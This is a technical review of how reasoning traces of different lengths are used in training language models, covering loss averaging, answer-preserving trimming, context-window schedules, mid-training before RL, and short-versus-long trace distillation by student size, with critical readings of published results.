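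Long traces can crowd out short ones within a single batch as well. If the loss is an average over all output tokens, a 30,000-token response counts a hundred times as much as a 300-token one. The developers of Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) found that a single stage of fine-tuning with this loss made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short answer. They added a second stage that averages the loss within each conversation first, so that both responses count equally:

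$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B}\left(\frac{1}{|O_c|}\sum_{t \in O_c} \ell_t\right)$$

B is the set of conversations in the batch, O_c is the set of output tokens in conversation c, and ℓ_t is the loss on token t. This restored performance on the short answers, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

### Trimming a trace but keeping its answer

Bucketing postpones the long traces until the window is large enough. Zyphra wanted them in ZAYA1-8B's training from the start, when the window was only 4K. Instead of dropping the traces that didn't fit or cutting off their answers, Washbourne and colleagues shorten the reasoning and keep the answer, a method they call answer-preserving trimming. It applies four rules in order:

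1. If the whole conversation fits in the window, keep it unchanged.
2. If it doesn't, cut the end of the last reasoning trace, just before the answer, until the conversation fits.
3. If that isn't enough and the conversation has several turns, delete the reasoning from the earlier turns, keep their answers, and apply rule 2 again.
4. If the answers alone are too long for the window, discard the conversation.

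For example, a conversation might have a 300-token question, a 12,000-token trace and a 500-token answer. A 4K window holds 4,096 tokens, which leaves 3,296 for the trace after counting the question and answer. Rule 2 keeps the first 3,296 tokens of the trace, deletes the other 8,704 and places the answer directly after the cut. If an earlier turn had 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the conversation would not fit even with the whole last trace deleted, so rule 3 would remove the earlier reasoning first.

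Zyphra trimmed each dataset again for every new window size. The example above fits in full at 32K, and most of the reasoning datasets fit completely at 131K.

The argument for cutting the end of a trace is that the most useful material usually comes first. Early on, the model breaks the problem down, makes a plan and tries several approaches, while near the end it mostly works the chosen approach through to the answer. Cutting the end also leaves one continuous piece of reasoning, whereas cutting the middle would join two passages that don't follow from each other.

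This description doesn't fit every trace. On a hard problem, the approach that works may come late, after several that failed. If the trimming cut the long trace for the three-digit-number problem right after its first count, the student would train on reasoning that arrives at 66, followed by the answer 54. In the 12,000-token example, almost three quarters of the reasoning is missing, and the answer may depend on any part of it. The student then learns to produce an answer that its visible reasoning doesn't support, the same fault that Zhang and colleagues tried to filter out of traces written with the answer in view.

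Washbourne and colleagues acknowledge that the jump from the cut to the answer is artificial. They report that pass rates on reasoning tests stayed strong after pretraining and mid-training, and that they saw no failures specific to truncation. Their results show that trimming is compatible with a good model, but not that it helped, because they report no comparison with dropping the long traces, cutting them elsewhere or leaving reasoning data out of the 4K stages.

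Results from other settings are mixed. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), student models learned to operate websites from a teacher whose reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters per step. They completed 41.5% of tasks after training on the full reasoning and 33.6% after training on none. When each step's reasoning was cut to 500 characters, they completed 31.0%, and at 250 characters 26.8%, both worse than with no reasoning. But those students finished their training on the cut traces, while ZAYA1-8B went on to train on nearly complete ones, which may have undone any harm from the cuts.

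Truncated traces can also teach a model to stop thinking when it reaches a limit. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that when a user capped the thinking phase, the model often compensated with a longer answer, and that including truncated traces in fine-tuning removed this habit. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), fine-tuning on 10,709 samples whose thinking was cut at 20,000 tokens had the opposite effect, raising the share of over-long responses on GPQA Diamond from 18.2% to 49.6%. Many of the samples had degenerated into loops or nonsense, and the student was apparently learning from those as well. The developers then restricted the loss on these samples to the marker that closes the thinking phase and the one that ends the response. The quality of the text before the cut therefore matters when trimming traces. ZAYA1-8B keeps the beginnings of traces, where loops are probably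 less common.

### Published schedules

Few developers publish their full schedule of window sizes and token counts. Several open models now have one on record:

| Model | Main pretraining | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 2.0 | 20T tokens at 4K | 150B at 32K, extension to 128K, then 600B rich in reasoning |
| K2-V2 | 12T at 8K | 1.77T at 8K, 590B at 64K, 229B at 128K, 131B at 512K |
| ZAYA1-8B | 12T at 4K | 1.2T at 32K, 660B at 131K |
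| Nemotron 3 Super | 25T at 8K | 34B at 1M, then 17B alternating between 1M and 4K |

Long traces make up 86.1% of ZAYA1-8B's 32K training stage, or roughly 1 trillion tokens, and 75.0% of its 131K stage, or roughly 500 billion. About two thirds of the long-trace training in these two stages therefore took place at 32K, although the final window is 131K. Naturally long documents, such as books, account for 0.8% of the 32K stage and 6.4% of the 131K stage.

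*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a family of models with 16 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The developers did little training to extend the context window. Only 20% of the data in the 32K stage consisted of 32K sequences, and they reached 128K with YaRN, a method of rescaling the rotary position embedding. Most of the mid-training came afterward, on 600 billion tokens with added reasoning traces. Yang and colleagues also recommend extending the window first.

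K2-V2's developers raised the context window and RoPE theta together. For 128K, they first tried a theta of 1 million, but long-context performance recovered only when they raised it to 10 million. They also kept at least 30% short data in every stage to preserve performance on short tasks. The 512K stage contains 4.8% of the mid-training tokens, but by the estimate above, it could account for up to 19% of the mid-training compute if each window held a single document. The stage did not help with mathematics, and AIME 2025 results slipped slightly. The developers explain that good reasoning data of that length is hard to find, so they relied mainly on books and code.

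Nemotron 3 Super's developers saw a similar minor drop in mathematics performance after the first 34 billion tokens of training at a 1-million-token context length, and added the alternating stage to repair it. Training at this length was feasible partly because most of the model's layers use Mamba, an alternative to attention whose compute per token doesn't grow with sequence length. Each sequence still needed 64-way context parallelism. For fine-tuning, the developers packed conversations into shorter windows of 256K and then 512K tokens.

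In 2026, developers are also training at these lengths on records of AI agents at work, which include the agents' reasoning, commands and tool output. In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mid-trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens at 256K, then fine-tuned them at 128K. A quarter of the mid-training tokens came from question-and-answer tasks built from agent records. The records average 83,000 tokens for coding and 66,000 for web search, far longer than most mathematics traces. They are long mainly because they contain files, search results and other tool output. The agent wrote only about 23% of the tokens in the coding records and 10% in the search records.

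## Short and long traces in mid-training, before reinforcement learning

Many developers now add reasoning traces in mid-training or even earlier, instead of waiting until fine-tuning. The main reason is that RL builds on what a model already does, so it can't reward a model for checking its work if the model never does so.

### What RL needs from a base model

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two 3-billion-parameter base models the same RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Even before RL, Qwen's solutions contained far more checking, backtracking, intermediate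 goals and working backwards from the target than Llama's.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that showed these behaviours, and it matched or exceeded Qwen in the RL that followed. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when the traces were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, so length alone did not explain the improvement.

Their next experiment is closer to mid-training. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text showed the four behaviours, then had a model rewrite both groups in the same question, thought and answer format. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama later kept up with Qwen in RL if it had trained on the pages that showed the behaviours, but improved little otherwise. Since both groups had the same format and number of tokens, this is good evidence that the behaviours themselves matter.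 However, the RL test was again Countdown, where most of the task is trying combinations and checking them.

Mid-training can also help RL teach models to solve harder problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL reliably extended the models' abilities when its training problems were slightly harder, with 11 to 14 operations. At equal compute, mid-training on these problems followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The solutions in this experiment are all direct, so it supports mid-training but doesn't compare short and long traces.

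The traces can come from the model itself instead of a stronger teacher. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found that mid-training a model on its own solutions, written with several approaches, helps later RL.

### The 20-billion-token comparison

*OctoThinker* tests whether mid-training can make Llama respond to RL as well as Qwen does. When the researchers applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-3B, the model learned to open with a boxed final answer and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. They therefore mid-trained several versions of the model, each on 20 billion tokens, and then applied RL to each version using the same problems.

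The choice of web text alone made a large difference. RL brought significant gains after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages that a language model had cleaned up. After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, the gains were marginal and the repetition returned.

The team then replaced 10% of the web text with question-and-answer data. One version used short traces from MegaMath-QA and the other long traces from OpenR1-Math-220K. Before RL, both additions helped only slightly. After RL, the model with short traces was no better than the one trained on web text alone. The model with long traces was clearly better for a while, but then its accuracy dropped suddenly and its responses became much longer.

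The team tried three repairs, one after another:

- **Instruction data.** They gave 1% of the mid-training mixture to general conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. This improved the long-trace model's scores after about 150 RL steps but did not prevent the collapse.
- **A different prompt.** The original RL prompt contained only the labels "Question" and "Answer". The new one described an assistant that thinks first and then gives its answer in a box. Response length grew more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training.
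- **A rising length limit.** The maximum response length was 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps, 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. With this schedule, accuracy kept improving and length grew steadily to the end of the run.

The last repair worked throughout the team's test, but only 80 steps of that test ran at the full limit, so a longer run might still have collapsed.

Instruction data also changed the result for short traces. With 1% instruction data in the mixture, the short-trace model overtook the version trained without it after 200 RL steps, and its response length grew more evenly. The finding that short traces don't help therefore applies only to the mixture without instruction data. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the traces, because the paper reports no run with only web text and instruction data.

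A more basic problem with comparing the short and long traces is that the two datasets differ in much more than length. MegaMath-QA comes from loosely curated web pages, while OpenR1-Math-220K pairs competition-style problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the problems, their difficulty and the quality of the writing also differ. In RL, the long-trace model had a response limit of 8,192 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the others. Repetition also differs, because ten per cent of the mixture is 2 billion tokens, which is about two passes through OpenR1-Math-220K but only a third of MegaMath-QA.

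In follow-up pilot runs of 10 billion tokens, the team compared MegaMath-QA with OpenR1-Math-220K and with OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of short solutions derived from standard mathematics datasets. They concluded that the source of the data strongly affected results after RL, and attributed MegaMath-QA's weak results to how much it differed from the test problems.

The long traces were also at a disadvantage because the mid-training window was only 8,192 tokens and some OpenR1 traces are longer than 10,000. More recent work uses much longer windows. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training on agent records with a 256K window. Adding 100 billion tokens of this training before the usual long-context stage improved RULER results at every length from 64K to 256K, though the extra tokens may account for some of the gain. The developers excluded tool output from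 the loss because training on it had lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by about 10 points.

### Short, long and mixed branches

*OctoThinker* built its final models by training Llama models of three sizes on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then splitting each into three branches trained on 20 billion tokens apiece. Every branch had 55% mathematical web text, 5% general web text, 10% instruction data and 30% question-and-answer data. In the pilot runs, raising the question-and-answer share above 30% had brought little further gain. For this share, the long branch used only long traces, the short branch used mainly OpenMathInstruct-2 and NuminaMath-1.5, and the mixed branch used two-thirds short traces and one-third long.

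These are the average scores before RL on GSM8K, MATH500 and two sets of competition problems:

| Size | Original Llama | After 200B tokens | Long branch | Mixed branch | Short branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 10.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 25.5 |
| 8B | 21.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 33.3 |

Before RL, the long branch was the weakest of the three at every size. The team then applied RL to the 1B and 3B models and reported the results as training curves, without a table of final scores. At 1B, the long branch remained slightly behind. At 3B, it reached about the same level as Qwen2.5-3B and moved marginally ahead of the mixed and short branches, especially on the harder tests.

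This is a fairer comparison than the first one, since the short traces now also come from competition-style sources and all branches include instruction data. The advantage of long traces shrinks from clear to marginal at 3B and disappears at 1B. The poor fit of MegaMath-QA therefore probably caused much of the original gap.

The ranking of the branches at 3B also changed during RL, so scores before RL were poor predictors of scores after it. The same happened when the team varied the amount of web text. Checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint was better after it.

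### Traces in pretraining

If traces help in mid-training, they might help even more in pretraining, where Zyphra already included them for ZAYA1-8B. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were reasoning data, either mostly short answers averaging about 550 tokens, long traces averaging over 10,000, or both. The team then fine-tuned all four on the same long traces:

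| Reasoning data in pretraining | Score after pretraining | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Long | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Short | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The two columns use different tests, and the tests used after fine-tuning are harder. Short data was far better than long data in pretraining, but long traces worked better in fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues attribute this to differences in diversity. The short set has 336 billion tokens from many fields, while the long set has 1.2 million examples, 71% of them mathematics.

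Two other factors could also explain the result. The long set contains at least 12 billion tokens, so filling 200 billion tokens of pretraining with it meant repeating it up to 17 times, whereas the short data did not need to be repeated. The pretraining window was also only 8,192 tokens, too short to fit the average long trace. The result shows that a small set of long traces is a poor substitute for a large, varied set of short answers, but not that short traces are better in general.

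The paper's main claim is that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. To test this, Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning of the model pretrained without reasoning data. Its score rose from 29.9 to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. The paper gives the gain as 7.4 points, apparently because its baseline is a lower average over several fine-tuning sets. After RL, the model pretrained on both kinds of reasoning data averaged 56.7 over eight tests, compared with 37.9 for the model pretrained on none. On AIME24 the scores were 45.2% and 12.3%.

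A gap of nearly 19 points after identical fine-tuning and RL is strong evidence that early reasoning data helps. The evidence that fine-tuning can't close the gap is weaker. Doubling the fine-tuning added 4.8 million samples, or roughly 50 billion tokens, about a quarter of the reasoning data used to pretrain the other models. These samples probably also repeated earlier ones, since the set has only 1.2 million examples. Some of the gap may also come from answers that the tests couldn't score. After the standard fine-tuning, the model without reasoning data got 15.9% on GPQA Diamond and the one pretrained on long traces got 8.5%, both well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

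### Mixing worked solutions with long traces

Long traces take a lot of compute to generate, but forums and textbooks contain many worked solutions that omit the exploration. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using such solutions to prepare a model for RL. The team had 421,000 solutions from Art of Problem Solving, averaging about 1,260 tokens, which are effectively short traces. They also had 152,000 correct long traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, averaging about 12,800 tokens.

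One way to use the solutions is next-chunk reasoning RL. The model reads the beginning of a solution, writes some reasoning and predicts what comes next. It gets a reward if the prediction matches the next token or, in another version, if a judge model finds that it matches the next sentence. This is meant to teach the model to fill in the reasoning that the solution leaves out.

The simpler alternative is to fine-tune on the worked solutions and the long traces together. Tang and colleagues started every method from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and finished with the same RL on mathematics problems. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems:

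| Preparation | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| Worked solutions, then long traces | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Both in one stage | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Long traces, then next-token RL | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Long traces, then next-sentence RL | 51.2 | 63.6 |

The mixed model finished first despite starting far behind, and it also led on the three tests outside competition mathematics. Next-chunk reasoning RL took more than 60 times as many GPU hours as fine-tuning on the same solutions, and adding it after mixed fine-tuning brought no further gain. However, the lead over next-token RL is only 3.1 points, and the two methods tie on AIME24.

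Next-chunk reasoning RL seems to gain little because the model can often predict the next piece of text without doing any mathematics. In one training example, a solution about 17²⁰¹⁰ ends right after the number of its fourth step, and the model reasons that the next word is probably "Compute". The next-token version trains only on the tokens the model is least certain about, yet the model could predict nearly half of a sample of these tokens without any reasoning.

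The mixed model scored low before RL largely because its format was inconsistent. It sometimes skipped its thinking phase or started it several times in one response. The worked solutions make up only 21% of the mixture's tokens but carry about 73% of the weight in the loss, because the loss is averaged within each response first. That may be why their format had such a strong effect. RL quickly restored a consistent format, and accuracy rose with it.

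The poor result of training on the same data in two stages is harder to explain. Tang and colleagues argue that the second stage, on long traces, overwrote part of what the model had learned from the worked solutions. On 100 problems from the worked solutions, the two-stage model scored 59.2% after RL, compared with 68.6% for the mixed model. But forgetting would at most cancel the benefit of the first stage, so it doesn't explain why the two-stage model finished seven points below the model that had never seen the worked solutions. The table of results may also contain a copying error, since these two models have nearly identical scores before RL on four of the nine tests.

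The mixed model's success may not conflict with *OctoThinker*, where the mixed branch did slightly worse than the long branch at 3B, because the two studies mixed their data differently. *OctoThinker* replaced long traces with short ones at a fixed budget, while Tang and colleagues kept all their long traces and added solutions to new problems. Part of their gain over long traces alone may therefore come from the extra problems. They also tested only one mixing ratio and trained only on mathematical data.

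Mid-training does not visibly improve every base model. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), supervised mid-training lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, whether it used raw text or thinking data. Further RL-based mid-training raised the average to 36.6%, just above the original 35.7%. Qwen3's pretraining may already have covered much of what the model could learn from this data. But these scores were measured before the final RL stage, and the model that finished best in Tang and colleagues' work scored worst at that point.

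## Fine-tuning on short or long traces: direct comparisons and the role of model size

Student models with about 7 billion parameters or more usually learn more from fine-tuning on long traces than on short ones. Those with 3 billion or fewer have often done better when trained on short traces, though the training settings seem to explain some of that difference. Most comparisons also change something besides trace length, usually the teacher model.

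### Where short and long traces level off

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on growing amounts of each kind of trace. (This is the conference version of the paper by Yeo and colleagues; Yang and Yeo are the same person.) They sampled up to 256 solutions to each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set and kept the correct ones, so their larger training sets have more solutions to the same problems.

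| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| Longest solution allowed | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| MATH500 after fine-tuning | Levels off below 55% | Above 70% and still rising |
| Further gain from RL | Almost none | Over 3 points |

Increasing the short-trace training data from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens raised the MATH500 score by only about 3 points. At the same number of tokens, long traces gave better results even though they contained fewer solutions.

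The RL stage used the same 7,500 problems, with a reward that was slightly higher for short correct answers than for long ones and penalized short wrong answers much more than long ones. This encourages longer reasoning when a model is likely to fail. A model that has only seen direct solutions may not be able to use the extra tokens productively, which would fit the finding of Gandhi and colleagues that RL builds on behaviours a model already has.

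The two teachers differ in size and training as well as in the length of their solutions. The short-trace teacher was among the best of its kind, so a weak teacher is an unlikely explanation for the early plateau. Sampling temperature is a more plausible one. The researchers sampled the short solutions at 0.7 because the short-trace teacher produced a noticeable amount of nonsense at 1.0. Solutions vary less at the lower temperature, so the 200th short solution to a problem may have added little new information.

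Another of their experiments compares two kinds of long trace. One kind came from QwQ-32B-Preview. For the other, the researchers prompted an ordinary model to clarify the problem, break it down and solve it step by step, while OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the reflections. With about 200,000 examples of either kind, the same Llama model scored:

| Long traces | Stage | MATH500 | AIME24 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
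|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Fine-tuning | 48.2 | 2.9 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Constructed | Then RL | 52.4 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| From QwQ | Fine-tuning | 54.1 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| From QwQ | Then RL | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

TheoremQA contains university-level science and mathematics questions, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects. The constructed traces did no better on MATH500 than ordinary short ones, so the long format doesn't explain the advantage of QwQ's traces. Yang, Tong and colleagues conclude that RL can't significantly improve a model first trained on constructed traces. That holds for three of the tests, but RL raised the MATH500 score by 4.2 points, almost as much as with QwQ's traces.

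Starting RL from long traces also has a drawback. The researchers fine-tuned both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on QwQ's traces, then ran RL with a plain reward for correct answers. Both models wrote longer and longer solutions until they ran into the 16K window, and their accuracy collapsed. The length-dependent reward was the remedy. (The Qwen model appears only in this test, so the plateau for short traces rests on one 8-billion-parameter model.)

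### Choosing among one teacher's traces

A comparison with a single teacher removes the largest of these differences. For *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, the researchers had QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, answer each of the 1,000 questions in the s1K set ten times. They built three training sets from the answers: S1-short with the shortest trace for each question, S1-long with the longest, and S1-random with a random one. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each:

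| Training set | GPQA Diamond | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT | Contest average | Thinking tokens, contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-short | 64.8 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 45.2 | 57.9 | 16,706 |
| S1-random | 62.5 | 68.8 | 59.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 17,729 |
| S1-long | 63.7 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 42.1 | 56.0 | 18,094 |

All three sets come from a reasoning model, so this experiment compares long traces with even longer ones. When QwQ-32B solved contest problems 20 times each, the shortest trace for each problem averaged about 10,100 tokens and the longest about 21,900. So the result doesn't conflict with the advantage of long traces over direct solutions of a few hundred tokens.

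S1-short leads S1-random by only 1.6 points, about one or two of the 90 contest problems, and nearly all of that lead comes from HMMT. Selecting traces by length probably also changed how many of the solutions were correct. On the contest problems, QwQ-32B's shortest traces were correct 71.1% of the time and its longest 56.7%, so S1-short should contain more correct solutions unless a filter removed the wrong ones.

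Fine-tuning on S1-short reduced the students' thinking tokens by only 5.8% compared with S1-random, even though QwQ's shortest traces on contest problems were about 31% shorter than its randomly chosen ones. Choosing the shortest traces looks like a harmless default for a builder who already has several solutions per question, but it won't shorten the student's own traces much.

A fair comparison of short and long traces requires the same teacher to write both, as in *Scale or Reason?* (2025). Its teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answers every prompt once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and the students are Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Because the teacher's weights and the prompts stay the same, the two training sets differ in whether they include reasoning traces. Including the traces changes both length and exploration, so this design can't separate their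 effects.

### Long traces in a chat model

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which Mistral trained in separate chat and reasoning versions. For the chat version, Mistral varied the share of long traces in the fine-tuning data. A larger share raised scores on science and mathematics tests but made the replies worse, adding excessive reflection, internal monologue and backtracking.

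One of their examples asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, so b + 7 must divide 56. The possible bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70. The model gets this right, but its reply opens with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step" and includes passages such as "Wait, but let's check another way". A reasoning model would normally put this text in a separate thinking phase, but a chat model gives it to the user as the reply.

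The developers give no scores for the different shares, so it's hard to judge how good the tradeoff was. They paired the long traces with carefully written system prompts, which evidently didn't keep their style out of chat responses. For the separate reasoning version, they fine-tuned on both short and long traces and put a special system prompt before the long ones.

### Results by student size

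The best-known evidence that small students need short traces comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over MATH, GSM8K, AIME24, AMC 2023 (an easier high-school contest) and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

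| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
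| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Which trace length works better changes between 3 and 7 billion parameters in the Qwen family and between 3 and 8 billion in the Llama family, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Individual gaps are less certain. For Qwen2.5-3B, two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap. The largest gap, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, is partly explained by the fact that the same model wrote the short traces. With short traces the student was practising its own solutions, while with long traces it was learning from a reasoning model.

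*OctoThinker* shows a weak form of the same pattern in mid-training, where the long branch ended slightly behind at 1 billion parameters and slightly ahead at 3 billion.

Very small students can apparently have trouble learning from a large teacher's solutions even when those solutions are short. Li, Yue and colleagues also compared short solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with short solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The smallest Qwen student scored 16.9 with the large teacher and 20.4 with the small one, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with the large teacher and 42.3 with the small one.

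### Mixing short and long traces

The remedy that Li, Yue and colleagues propose, Mix Distillation, combines both kinds of data. Its Mix-Long version has one long trace for every four short ones. These are the averages over the same five tests for two students with 3 billion parameters:

| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces from QwQ | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Long traces from DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.5 | 33.3 |
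| Short traces | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Mix-Long | 45.9 | 35.1 |

The Qwen student's responses averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short traces and 1,249 after the mixture. The student trained on the mixture kept some of the branching from the long traces in much shorter responses. In one published case, the long-trace student repeated its thoughts without stopping, the short-trace student gave a wrong answer, and the mixed student tried an alternative and got the problem right.

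The gain over short traces is 2.5 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama. Three of the 40 AMC problems account for 1.5 of Qwen's points. Its 3.7-point gain on the much larger MATH test is more convincing. The researchers tried several proportions on the five tests and found that one fifth did best, so the scores for that proportion are probably slightly inflated.

Blending teachers is another way to produce traces between short and long. *MI-Distillation* (2026) interpolates between the weights of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model to create a range of teachers. It then uses the student model to score their solutions and selects those that are informative but still learnable. The method consistently improved small students over strong baselines. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), students of blended teachers typically do best at an intermediate blend.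 But the teacher's style also changes across the blends, until it stops thinking altogether, so these results don't isolate the effect of length any better than the others do.

### The drop after a few thousand long traces

A training set of 7,500 problems is small, so small students might simply need more long traces. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, tested this with nine instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions from OpenR1-Math-220k, leaving out the fewer than 1% that exceeded 16,384 tokens, and trained each model on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 examples. The scores below are averages over AIME24, AMC 2023 and MATH500:

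| Student | Before fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14% | 11% after 220,000 examples |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24% | About a quarter of its original score after 8,000, and 15% after 220,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | Slightly above its original score after 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 45% after 8,000, well above its original score after 16,000, and 66% after 32,000 |

Luo and colleagues call the initial drop Long CoT Degradation. It occurred in all three model families, even in the largest student. Larger students recovered with less data. The two smallest in the table never returned to their starting performance, despite training on almost 30 times as much data as the first set contained.

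Responses became much longer as accuracy dropped after 8,000 training examples, then shortened as accuracy recovered. After 32,000 examples, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged about 4,000 tokens per response on MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged about 5,000 tokens and had a lower accuracy of 53%.

This experiment had no short-trace group, so it can't show whether short traces would have done better. According to the published settings, every run made between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, but the batch size grew with the data, from 8 examples per update for the smallest set to 128 for the two largest. The smallest set therefore had both the least data and the noisiest updates. The learning rate was the same for every set, and it was ten times the one Yang, Tong and colleagues used with batches of 256. Luo and colleagues chose their settings after a preliminary search, but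 overly aggressive training could still explain part of the drop at 8,000 examples.

Fine-tuning small student models on long traces improved their results after RL, but only when there were enough traces. Luo and colleagues ran the same RL on Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Models first fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces stayed below those that had not been fine-tuned. Models fine-tuned on 128,000 improved faster and finished much higher than both. With the larger set, even the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which long traces had made worse before RL, ended 13% above the model without fine-tuning.

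### Retests in 2026

By 2026, it was a standard finding that small students struggle to learn from long traces. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, from November, still summarises the field that way. However, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found a serious gap in the original evidence, which compared students only with one another.

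They repeated the experiment on the published data with Qwen2.5 students from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and also tested each model before fine-tuning. In most cases, fine-tuning made the student worse, so the original comparison had mostly measured which traces did less damage. These students had already been through extensive instruction tuning, often including mathematics, and training on 7,500 more solutions from another model may have disrupted existing skills more than it added new ones. The base Llama model that gained so much from long traces had no earlier instruction tuning to disrupt.

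Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle the cause, but they found that runs with fewer parameter updates lost less accuracy on MATH500. Much of the apparent success of one earlier remedy for the gap between teacher and student also came from settings that reduced the number of updates. Mix Distillation's gain of two or three points needs to be checked for the same effect before anyone relies on it.

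They then looked for tasks where fine-tuning should help. From BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, they chose 15 on which the teachers scored over 30 points higher than the students on average. They also kept every correct solution from each teacher. The original study had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which discarded the extra problems a stronger teacher could solve. Fine-tuning on short or long traces helped consistently on ten of the 15 tasks. The expected pattern, in which short traces are better for the smallest students and their advantage fades as students get larger, appeared on only two of those ten.

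This is good evidence that the pattern isn't universal, but it doesn't show that long traces are better for small students. Most of the results come from single runs on small test sets, and because all correct solutions are kept, the amount of data varies along with the traces. BIG-Bench Hard tasks are also quite different from contest mathematics. The analysis is new, but the students are Qwen2.5 models, which are from an older generation.

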